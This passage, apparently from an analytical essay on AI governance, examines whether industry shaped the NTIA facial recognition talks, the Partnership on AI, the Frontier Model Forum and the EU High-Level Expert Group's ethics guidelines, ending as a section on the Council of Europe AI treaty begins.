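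The Illinois law also affected companies that had made no promises. Larose (2015), a privacy lawyer, noted that Facebook was already being sued under it. Facebook eventually settled that lawsuit for $650 million. In *Tech Industry's Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups*, Roberts (2016) reported that the technology industry tried to get the law revoked but failed in May 2016, a few weeks before the NTIA talks ended.

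The best practices seem to have changed very little. Trade associations praised them. Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* quotes a statement that thanked the participants who had stayed and called the best practices the first nationwide guidance on responsible commercial use. Roberts expected things to go on as before. NTIA's page about the talks, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, links to seven statements about the document but lists no company that committed to follow it. Some firms may have quietly adopted parts of it, but this would be hard to detect because the document lets each company choose how to apply it.

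The walkout affected how people described the result. NTIA's page credits the consensus to "a group of stakeholders", while Roberts told Fortune's readers that the industry had written the guidelines. Michelle De Mooy of the Center for Democracy & Technology called them "vague" and "toothless", and said the working group had never tried to bring the public interest groups back. Szabo had said in July 2015 that the industry still encouraged all interested parties to take part, according to Biometric Update, but this general invitation offered the groups nothing new on consent.

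### What happens if the talks fail

Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America argued in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that the process was inherently flawed because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. If the parties failed to agree, companies in most states could carry on as before.

Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, extends this point to NTIA's privacy talks in general. In legal scholarship, a "penalty default" is a rule that applies if the parties do not agree and is unpleasant enough to make them negotiate. Kaminski argues that weak federal privacy law left the talks without one. Companies might even see the talks themselves as the penalty, because a code could only add to their obligations.

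Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose companies gain 2 points from the good publicity a code brings and lose 1 for each point of strictness. If failed talks lead to no rule, companies will accept a strictness of at most 2, so they cannot make a deal with advocates who prefer no code to one below 4. Now suppose failure would bring a 50% chance of a statute with a strictness of 8. Companies would then expect to lose 4 points if talks failed, so they will accept a code as strict as 6, which also gives them a net loss of 4. Advocates can expect an average strictness of 4 from walking away, so any code between 4 and 6 is at least as good as failure for both sides. Only the second case leaves room for an agreement, although the members and the voting rule are the same in both.

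The advocates also had alternatives, such as putting their time into state legislatures. Bedoya said they worried that the talks would endorse an industry code that undermined the Illinois and Texas laws. Signing a weak code could therefore have left consumers worse off than having none. By leaving, the groups could withdraw their endorsement, as Access Now later did when it resigned from the Partnership on AI, but they could not end the talks, as the advertisers who left Do Not Track could.

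Earlier NTIA talks on mobile apps complicate the argument. Federal privacy law was no stronger then, yet the talks produced a code that some companies adopted. Two privacy groups declined to endorse it. The code mainly covered short notices telling users what data an app collects. Such notices burden a company much less than asking permission does, so an industry might accept them for the publicity alone. Agreement is still possible without a legal threat, but advocates can probably win only requests that place little burden on companies.

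## The Partnership on AI and the industry-only Frontier Model Forum

In September 2016, three months after the NTIA talks ended, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a US non-profit that studies how AI affects society and recommends good practice. Apple joined as another founding member early in 2017, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017). Some groups that had walked out of the NTIA talks soon joined PAI. The ACLU was already a partner when EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology joined in 2017, Axios reported.

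In 2023 four AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only companies. Five of its six current members are also PAI partners, so comparing the two bodies shows what many of the same firms do with and without campaign groups as fellow members. The comparison is rough, because the founders gave the two bodies different purposes.

### An evenly split board and a staff that writes

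PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the original board had six of each, with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind sharing a seat that rotates every year. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported that the directors who joined in January 2017 included Tom Gruber, who worked on Apple's Siri.

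PAI's directors are split six to six, like the twelve-seat committee described earlier, but they do not vote on texts. They approve the overall research plan and any new partners. PAI's rules bar them from involvement in the findings of individual projects, so that PAI can publish recommendations that may hurt the founding companies' profits. Staff write the reports with contributions from partners, and PAI describes no partner vote on the result. Directors could still have influence earlier, when they decide what PAI should work on, but this would be hard to detect because a project that never starts leaves no drafts to compare.

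Partners take on few duties. Companies make an annual contribution, but PAI's published terms do not oblige anyone to follow its recommendations.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) had over 80 partners by April 2019 and over 100 by October 2020, more than half of them non-profits. By October 2025, it counted more than 140 organisations in 17 countries. Fewer than 30 of the organisations on its 2025 list are businesses, but businesses hold half the board seats.

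Businesses also provided 53% of PAI's income in 2025, and philanthropy provided 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's annual report. As a safeguard, PAI treats its main corporate funding as a gift towards general running costs that companies can't tie to a particular project, so a company can't buy a favourable study or cancel the grant behind an unfavourable one. Companies can still stop giving, and staff who depend on them for over half their budget have a reason to keep that in mind, even if no company threatens to do so.

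### Risk scores for people awaiting trial

One of PAI's first public stands was about software that estimates risks such as a defendant missing a court date. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which would have abolished cash bail and expanded the use of such software to decide whom to hold before trial. The law required the Judicial Council of California to address bias in the tools, and that November PAI's staff asked academic partners to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

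The MIT Media Lab was one of those partners. Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate researcher there, describes the argument that followed in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). He and his colleagues opposed the tools outright, partly because the tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, which are a poor guide to what individuals do. They thought PAI's draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. One colleague wrote that no non-profit "has any power in PAI". Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained to David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund, that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame urged Ito to quit, but the lab stayed and was still on PAI's partner list in 2025.

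According to Ochigame, PAI's staff responded to the criticism by adding a sentence to note that many experts think nobody can justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. He calls this a "meek concession".

PAI published its full *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on 26 April 2019, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019). Between 30 and 40 partner organisations had suggested or written parts of the report, but staff warned readers not to attribute its views to any of them. The report lists ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements that courts and legislatures should address before using the tools further. For example, the training data must measure what the tool is supposed to predict, and outside researchers must be able to examine the design. As a general principle,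 the report opposes detaining anyone based on these tools alone, though it accepts that using them to release more people automatically might be reasonable.

An overwhelming majority of the experts PAI consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready for use in detaining people without an individual hearing, but they disagreed about whether better tools ever could be. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, likewise writes on his homepage that it agreed on the requirements but not on whether courts should ever use such systems. The Media Lab group's main objection therefore concerned the question PAI left open.

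Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had helped to introduce pretrial risk assessments, announced within days that it agreed with PAI's principles, in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). This might be the kind of legitimation that Ochigame's colleagues feared. But accepting ten demanding requirements, most of which existing tools fail, is also a substantial concession on paper.

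According to Ochigame, none of PAI's biggest members sold pretrial tools, so the report could not have changed much at those members. He thinks this made the concession easier. There is also no good evidence that the report changed the law. California's voters rejected Senate Bill 10 in November 2020, but the bail industry had pushed for that referendum and had its own reasons to oppose the law. If Ochigame's account of the added sentence is right, members probably did influence the report's text. A fuller test would need the drafts and the partners' comments on them.

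PAI deliberately focused on criminal justice. Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, defended that choice in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI* when journalists were paying more attention to facial recognition, which several of PAI's founders sold.

### Access Now's resignation

PAI published an educational resource on facial recognition in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. Access Now, an international digital rights group, wanted a ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It resigned from PAI in October 2020, about a year after joining.

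In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within PAI. It had hoped to affect corporate behaviour but did not find that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It added that partners' "radically differing views" had led to publications of little use to its own work.

Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she told VentureBeat (2020) that companies such as Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge that PAI oversaw. She also believed that PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but would not name the organisations.

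Neither side proved its case. A company can enter a detection contest without changing any product, and nobody can check a change at an unnamed firm. But Access Now had been a partner for only about a year and might not have known about changes inside companies. PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders would have had no record of a campaign group persuading a company to accept a rule it disliked.

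In June 2020, during mass protests over racism and policing, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to police. PAI had taken no position on such sales, so it is hard to credit PAI with their decisions.

Access Now's departure also differed from the NTIA walkout because PAI had no draft rule that could be weakened. Access Now acknowledged that PAI's publications could never match its own position. PAI looks for practices that companies and critics can both accept, while Access Now's main demand was that companies stop selling some products. The letter is therefore better evidence that the two organizations were a poor match than that Access Now lost a particular dispute.

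EFF, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch were PAI members when Access Now left, but none is on the 2025 partner list. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology are still on it. Without knowing why or when the three groups left, we can't say they shared Access Now's complaints, but the rights groups that remain are not a random sample of those that joined.

### Labels for synthetic media

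PAI's framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has made or altered, is a better test of conduct because companies publicly endorsed it. PAI launched it in February 2023 with supporters that included OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC. The voluntary framework gives separate advice to toolmakers, content creators and distributors. Much of it concerns disclosure, which can be direct, such as a visible label, or indirect, such as a watermark or information stored in the file.

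Supporters also write case studies about how they have dealt with the issues in practice. According to Partnership on AI (PAI), 18 organisations had done so by 2025, and the final round came from Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa. This is more evidence than PAI has for its other publications. But the supporters wrote the studies themselves, and some, such as PAI's *How an AI-manipulated video caused harm during South African elections*, are more about problems in the world than about changes the supporter made. Truepic, which makes tools for verifying images, described how disclosure could help prosecutors.

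Many supporters were also committed to labelling before PAI's framework existed. In 2021, Adobe, the BBC and Truepic helped found a coalition to develop a technical standard for recording where an image came from and how it was edited. They would probably have kept labelling content without PAI, so their support for the framework is an example of the selection problem described in the first section.

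In March 2023, a few weeks after the launch, TikTok announced that users would have to disclose realistic AI-made scenes. PAI's discussions may have influenced this rule, but the timing is equally consistent with TikTok having already decided on it and supporting a framework that went no further. Companies could also anticipate the deepfake requirements in the EU's forthcoming AI Act.

Companies therefore did change their labelling practices at about the right time for PAI to have been the cause, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was. A dated internal document showing that a company had planned to leave content unlabelled but reconsidered because of the framework would be much more convincing than another case study.

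### Guidance on releasing foundation models

In October 2023 PAI published draft guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. A developer selects descriptions of its model's capability and planned release, for example with downloadable weights or only through a paid service. The guidance then lists practices suited to that combination.

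It seems to have no public roster of supporters like the one for synthetic media, so its uptake is harder to track. In 2025, PAI published a progress report on how developers were documenting the effects of their models after release. PAI's annual report notes that NIST, the US standards agency, cited this work. The citation shows that officials had read the work, but not that any developer acted on it.

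*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an outside measure, scores major developers on what they disclose. The average score fell in 2025, which one would not expect if developers were following PAI's guidance, although the researchers had also changed their indicators. A rise would have been hard to attribute to PAI, because the researchers contact the companies they score and encourage them to disclose more. PAI has also compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks, each of which gives developers another reason to publish information.

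The three publications compare as follows:

| PAI publication | Named company supporters | Did company conduct change? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk report, 2019 | None; staff disclaimed any member's endorsement | Unlikely at the largest members, which did not sell the tools | Ochigame's account |
| Synthetic media framework, 2023 | Yes, among 18 supporters | Yes at some, but PAI's part in it is unclear | Case studies that supporters wrote |
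| Foundation model guidance, 2023 | No comparable roster | No visible effect | PAI's progress report; an outside index |

### New advisers since 2025

PAI has since added two advisory groups. It announced the SAIGE Council, a panel of 13 researchers and other experts, on 29 October 2025, and a European Steering Committee on 14 December, according to the dates on PAI's *Workstream* page.

The council is supposed to keep PAI's work independent and rigorous. Its first members, announced by PAI, came mostly from universities but included people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face. PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, chairs it. The council advises on PAI's strategy and, according to PAI's *SAIGE Council*, should eventually help produce a public roadmap. It has no stated power to stop or change a publication.

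Partnership on AI (PAI) announced in December 2024 that Microsoft had provided the founding gift for the fund behind the council. The gift is in tension with PAI's policy on corporate money, because a company gave money for a specific purpose, which was to support a body meant to protect PAI's independence. The gift may well comply, though, since the policy covers only "primary" corporate funding.

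The European committee had 18 inaugural members, including staff of Google DeepMind, Amazon and OpenAI, and of civil society groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Partnership on AI (PAI) asked it to advise on programmes and partnerships and to explore subjects such as auditing and AI agents. One member, Peter Van Dyck of the law firm A&O Shearman, said PAI gives his firm "a seat at the table", which he called critical for advising its clients, so joining can benefit a member even if the member never changes a text.

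Partnership on AI (PAI) announced that Jatin Aythora of the BBC replaced Apple's Jerremy Holland as board chair in 2026. The new vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab. None of the three new leaders works for a company that founded PAI, though those companies can still hold seats. PAI also reported that five more partners joined that year, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds tests for AI systems.

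### A forum for developers only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. It focuses on severe risks to public safety, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
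|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 140 companies, non-profits, universities and others | Six companies |
| Board | Half companies, half non-profits | Representatives of member companies |
| Income | 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic in 2025 | Member fees; $3 million in the 2025 financial year |
| Conditions for companies | Board approval and an annual contribution | Frontier capability, published risk guidelines, safety reviews and three years of funding |
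| Typical subjects | Work, media, inclusion, documentation | Biological and cyber risks, model security, safety tests |

The Frontier Model Forum has no campaign groups as members, yet it asks more of its companies than PAI does. Under the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, disclose how it evaluates and reduces them, and have a review process that may delay or suspend a release. PAI could ask for the same, but it might then lose companies that pay for its work. The Forum's criteria may not have changed any firm's conduct, since its founders had a strong incentive to choose conditions they already met.

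The founders promised in 2023 to set up an advisory board to guide the Forum's strategy, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). The governance description in the Forum's *Our mission* mentions only an executive director and an operating board of member companies. Most of the six delegates named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy or public affairs. One of them, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, was also on PAI's board in December 2024.

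Outsiders take part in the Forum's work but don't govern it. Outside biosafety experts attend its working groups, and the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists pay for, supports independent researchers. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that safety teams can use to measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

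Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports released by the end of July 2026. The Forum says it does not lobby, but the same list includes comments on US government proposals and testimony to a House subcommittee. Ochigame had similarly criticised PAI for denying it was a lobbying organisation while its staff hoped to influence California's bail law.

The Forum's best claim to have changed conduct is an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that member firms had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and that this had helped them improve safety.

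This is a plausible benefit of limiting membership to developers. A company might hesitate to describe an unpatched flaw to a rival under a confidentiality agreement, and would hesitate far more in front of 140 organisations. However, the Forum gives no figures for how much its members shared or what they fixed, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking. Lyons's unnamed examples had the same weakness, but the Forum at least has a signed agreement, which makes it more likely that companies started doing something new.

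### What developers should disclose

Both bodies published work in 2025 on what developers should tell others about their models. In March the Forum released a brief on reporting the results of biological safety tests. It sorts the information into what developers should share with the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. PAI's progress report covered documenting the effects of foundation models after release, in any field. A companion PAI report argued that transparency efforts largely leave out effects on workers, and that disclosure should cover workers, inform them and involve them.

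PAI's scope is much wider, but the Forum is more specific about which audience should see what. A safety team deciding whether to publish a test result would probably get more immediate help from the Forum's three tiers. However, the Forum's brief is about biological tests, so it doesn't cover whether a model is affecting wages or jobs.

The absence of other members matters most in decisions about what to keep private. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help an attacker. But a developer may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing or would delay a launch. The Forum's brief reflects "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". Outside biosafety experts informed this work, but no consumer group or journalist had a seat from which to argue for publishing more. A mixed body might have chosen to keep the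 same information private, but the companies would have had to defend that choice to people who did not share their interests.

The Forum will probably get its tiers adopted more easily, because the companies that would apply them helped write them. For the same reason, a company that follows the tiers may only be doing what it already did. PAI can point to the NIST citation, but neither body has published how many developers have changed what they disclose.

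Even full uptake would not show whether the public is safer. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science, found in its November 2025 update that the effectiveness of current safeguards is often uncertain and varies between uses. Membership does appear to be related to which harms get attention, since PAI's agenda includes labour and discrimination while the Forum's includes weapons and hacking. But the Forum's founders chose that focus when they set it up, so adding a few campaign groups now would not necessarily change it.

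### Plans for a self-regulator

Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now want a body with more authority. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

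Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. As of late September, nobody had set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

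The model is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Siegel had suggested something similar for search and social media companies in 2018, during the exchange where Ito complained about PAI. Ito answered that civil society was not well represented in industry groups. Siegel replied that FINRA is not an industry group and that the industry only pays for it.

US law also generally requires firms that sell securities to the US public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. If the AI companies proceed without a government partner, a developer that dislikes the authority's standards could leave, as a company can already leave PAI or the Forum.

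## The EU expert group of 2018 to 2020 and its ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy advice for the EU and its member states. Neither document would be binding, but the Commission proposes EU laws, so its officials could turn a clause from either one into a bill years later.

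Some members wanted the guidelines to set "red lines", meaning uses of AI that would be ruled out altogether. The guidelines the group published in April 2019 contain none. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, blamed its industry members and accused them of "ethics washing".

### Fifty-two seats

The European Commission planned a group of up to 30 people in its call for applications but appointed 52. According to Palladino's *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, 19 sat in a personal capacity and 30 represented organisations such as companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups. One more represented small technology firms in general, and two came from public bodies. The Advisory Forum that now helps the Commission apply the AI Act has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent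 experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

Counts by sector vary with the method. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted 23 from companies but added people from lobby associations, which brought industry to 26, half the group. Breton (2022), then the EU's internal market commissioner, gave the European Parliament the Commission's figures for the final 50 members, after some departures and replacements: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public authorities. Only Breton counts public authorities separately, so Metzinger's ten civil society members may include a few officials.

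The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. An SAP employee was also a member, and SAP belonged to Digitaleurope, a lobby association that had a seat too. Klöver and Fanta therefore counted SAP as represented three times. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told them that industry dominated the group and that no member was an academic expert on data protection.

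Members who sat in a personal capacity were supposed to have no conflict of interest, but the Commission refused to release their declarations because they contained personal data, according to Journalist Support's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The article notes that Access Now, a member of both the expert group and the Partnership on AI, also received money from technology companies.

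The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, chose the group's members and ran its secretariat. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group acted at the department's request, and the department could replace any member who missed two meetings in a row.

### Consensus among 52 people

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest account of how the group agreed on text. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process well and had some reason to defend it. The rules required consensus and allowed a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but nobody did, including Metzinger. According to the first page of the guidelines, however, members do not necessarily agree with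 every statement.

Smuha argues that consensus prevented any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views on the others. It did prevent them from adding text unilaterally, but industry members could still block a sentence, such as one ruling out face recognition, by withholding agreement. A simple majority vote might not have helped supporters of such a sentence much, because the 26 industry members could have tied any vote by voting together.

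Time was also short. The group had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, and met nine times. It was also working on the policy advice until November 2018, when it suspended that work for fear of finishing the guidelines late.

### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held several workshops and proposed ruling out, among other things:

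- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens, as in China
- automatic identification of people by face recognition
- AI systems that conceal what they are

According to Metzinger, many industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. He wrote in a newspaper article that Ala-Pietilä had earlier asked him to take out "non-negotiable". Pachl, who was also in the room, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, helped get "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

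The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December. The draft kept the four uses, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the group admitted that it had not agreed on how concerning they were. It wrote that large-scale scoring of people's morals by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, "especially when used not in accordance with fundamental rights", but it did not draw a red line against the practice. On autonomous weapons, the group supported the European Parliament's call for a common legal position, but noted that such weapons could reduce collateral damage.

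So the main softening came before the public saw any text. The Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft, but comparing them with the final version cannot show who removed the red lines. The group did not publish transcripts of its meetings, so the evidence is the testimony of two members who disliked the outcome. Their accounts agree, and the people they accused have not publicly contradicted them in detail. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he is not a neutral witness because he had helped Metzinger write passages that the group did not use.

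In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group moved the concerns from the chapter on principles to a list of examples at the end. But it tightened the wording on scoring, which now also covered private actors and required a clear justification. It also added a general rule about conflicts between principles. Some rights "cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and if developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. This is a kind of prohibition, but developers decide when it applies. Metzinger acknowledged the rule in his slides, directly below his complaint that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

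Pressure to delete text came from academics as well as industry. The December draft had a section on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness and an AI that repeatedly improves itself and may "lose alignment with human values". Metzinger wanted to keep it. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. The members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting, and reduced it to a footnote that included the words "many others consider this unrealistic". Smuha says opinions on this question often did not divide by sector. By threatening to leave, two academics could apparently get a section removed, much as one determined member could in the twelve-seat committee under a unanimity rule.

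### The charge and the replies

Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or prevent regulation, as Times Higher Education reported in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). He thought governments did it too. He criticised the process more harshly than the guidelines themselves. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of but still the best in the world on the subject.

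Smuha replied that critics were blaming the group for its mandate, since the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines. She pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the Commission had never promised to hold off on new ones. After commenters complained that the draft blurred law and ethics, the group set up a small legal task force to review it. The final text requires trustworthy AI to be lawful as well as ethical, and repeats the December draft's assurance that the guidelines are no substitute for regulation. The Commission endorsed the group's seven main requirements on the day the guidelines came out.

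Access Now took a position between the two. Its *Laying down the law on AI* supported the guidelines' aims but called them only a first step. Daniel Leufer, an Access Now analyst, later said the organisation had criticised industry's dominance of the group and pushed for red lines from inside it.

Palladino studied what the members believed rather than who won. He used their CVs to link members who had belonged to the same organisations. This produced a network of 29 people, connected mainly through universities, engineering bodies and earlier AI ethics projects, and a separate network of seven people from companies. The other 16 had no such links, and members from civil society groups were most concentrated among them. He then coded articles and statements, mostly from before the group began, by the 40 members for whom he could find any. Of these 40 members, 28 wrote that AI brings both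 potential and risks, 25 favoured "human-centric" AI and 22 appealed to human or fundamental rights.

Palladino concludes that the group was an "epistemic community", a political science term for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. But few people who write about AI policy would deny that AI has both potential and risks, so agreement on such ideas is weak evidence of a shared outlook. Members from business warned against heavy-handed rules, while those from civil society wanted new laws. Palladino considers this gap narrower than in older debates about technology, but the ethics washing charge is about this disagreement.

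### The recommendations of June 2019

Pachl, a consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist she had criticised, jointly led the drafting of the policy advice. The group published the advice, which proposed 33 actions, on 26 June 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI*.

Eleven weeks after publishing guidelines without red lines, the group recommended a ban on mass scoring of citizens. It also called for limits on surveillance and asked the Commission to consider mandatory audits, record-keeping and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. These requests are hard to reconcile with the view that the group existed to prevent regulation. One possible reason for the change is that the guidelines were meant for companies and the recommendations for governments. Few European companies also sold Chinese-style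 scoring systems, so they probably had little business to lose by agreeing to a ban. PAI's largest members were in a similar position with pretrial risk scores.

Metzinger and Fanny Hidvégi, who represented Access Now, still publicly criticised the recommendations. According to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), much of the document only called for further study, and its proposals on emotion tracking were vague. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now credits the group with progress on some pressing concerns but finds too little on enforcement.

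In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) closely reads a selection of the group's recommendations and compares them with wider debates about governing AI. Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London, criticises how the group framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on, and argues that it largely ignored the power of the firms that control the infrastructure AI depends on. Those firms and their suppliers held seats, which might well have led the group to avoid the subject. But a close reading can't establish why the group left it out. Nobody has shown that a member proposed a passage on market power and had it rejected, and a group of academics might have overlooked the subject too.

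### How much of the AI Act came from the group?

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised in July 2019 to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission published a policy paper in February 2020 and a bill in April 2021, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The ethics guidelines did not prevent a law, if that was what companies had hoped for. Companies may have gained some time while the group's policy work was suspended, but the outgoing Commission was unlikely to propose a major law in its last months anyway.

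The group has its best claim to influence in the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The guidelines list seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

In the 2020 paper, the Commission drew on feedback from a trial of the guidelines and concluded that existing law already covered most of what the guidelines asked for. It proposed new duties to fill the gaps, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties became binding articles of the Act, and European committees are now writing technical standards for them. Environmental well-being, by contrast, appears mainly in provisions on voluntary codes. The Act's preamble, which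 creates no legal duties, names the group and lists its seven principles.

However, a group with different members might have produced much the same list. The December draft took its five principles from AI4People, a project led by Floridi that had drawn them from six earlier documents. The group dropped one of the five, "do good", after a dispute that Smuha says also cut across sectors. A month after the final guidelines, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles that largely matched them. But some of the same experts had worked on both texts, so the match is not independent evidence that different members would have chosen similar principles. Commission papers and more than 12 other policy documents cite the guidelines. Palladino treats these citations as evidence of the group's influence, but they show only that officials found the guidelines useful.

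The uses that Metzinger had wanted to rule out followed a less direct route:

| Use | Group's draft, December 2018 | Group's recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | "Endangers" freedom and autonomy | Ban on mass scoring | Ban if scores lead to unjustified or disproportionate harm, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Identifying people by their faces or other traits | "Strong concerns" unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Limits on mass surveillance | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
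| AI posing as human | People must always know | Possible rules making AI systems identify themselves | Duty to inform people, unless it is obvious |

The Act does not apply to military systems, so it contains nothing on autonomous weapons.

The group asked for a scoring ban almost two years before the Commission proposed one, and no earlier EU proposal for such a ban is as prominent. But the Commission left the idea out of its 2020 paper. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two members, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts. The Commission proposed the ban only in its 2021 bill, three months after about 60 campaign groups had written to it demanding red lines. Either the experts or the campaigners could have persuaded it, and the campaigners' case may have been easier to make because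 an official group, half of it from industry, had already asked for a ban.

In an October 2021 resolution on AI in criminal justice, Parliament explicitly supported the group's recommendation to ban mass scoring. The Commission's bill had covered only scoring by public authorities. Parliament and the member states later extended the ban to scoring by private companies, which the group had mentioned in April 2019.

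The group deserves less credit for the limits on face recognition. A leaked draft of the 2020 paper included a temporary ban on its use in public places, but the Commission removed the ban before publication. Campaigners then collected signatures across Europe for a permanent ban. In 2023 Parliament voted to prohibit live identification in public entirely, but governments insisted on exceptions for the police. Parliament also won a ban on most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, about which the group had given only vague advice.

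## Civil society's exclusion from drafting the Council of Europe AI treaty

In 2022 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on the first binding international treaty about AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Campaign groups were only observers on the committee, whereas they had been full members of the EU's expert group and could withhold their agreement from its texts. Within months, the states decided to draft the treaty without the groups present.

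### Who negotiated and who observed

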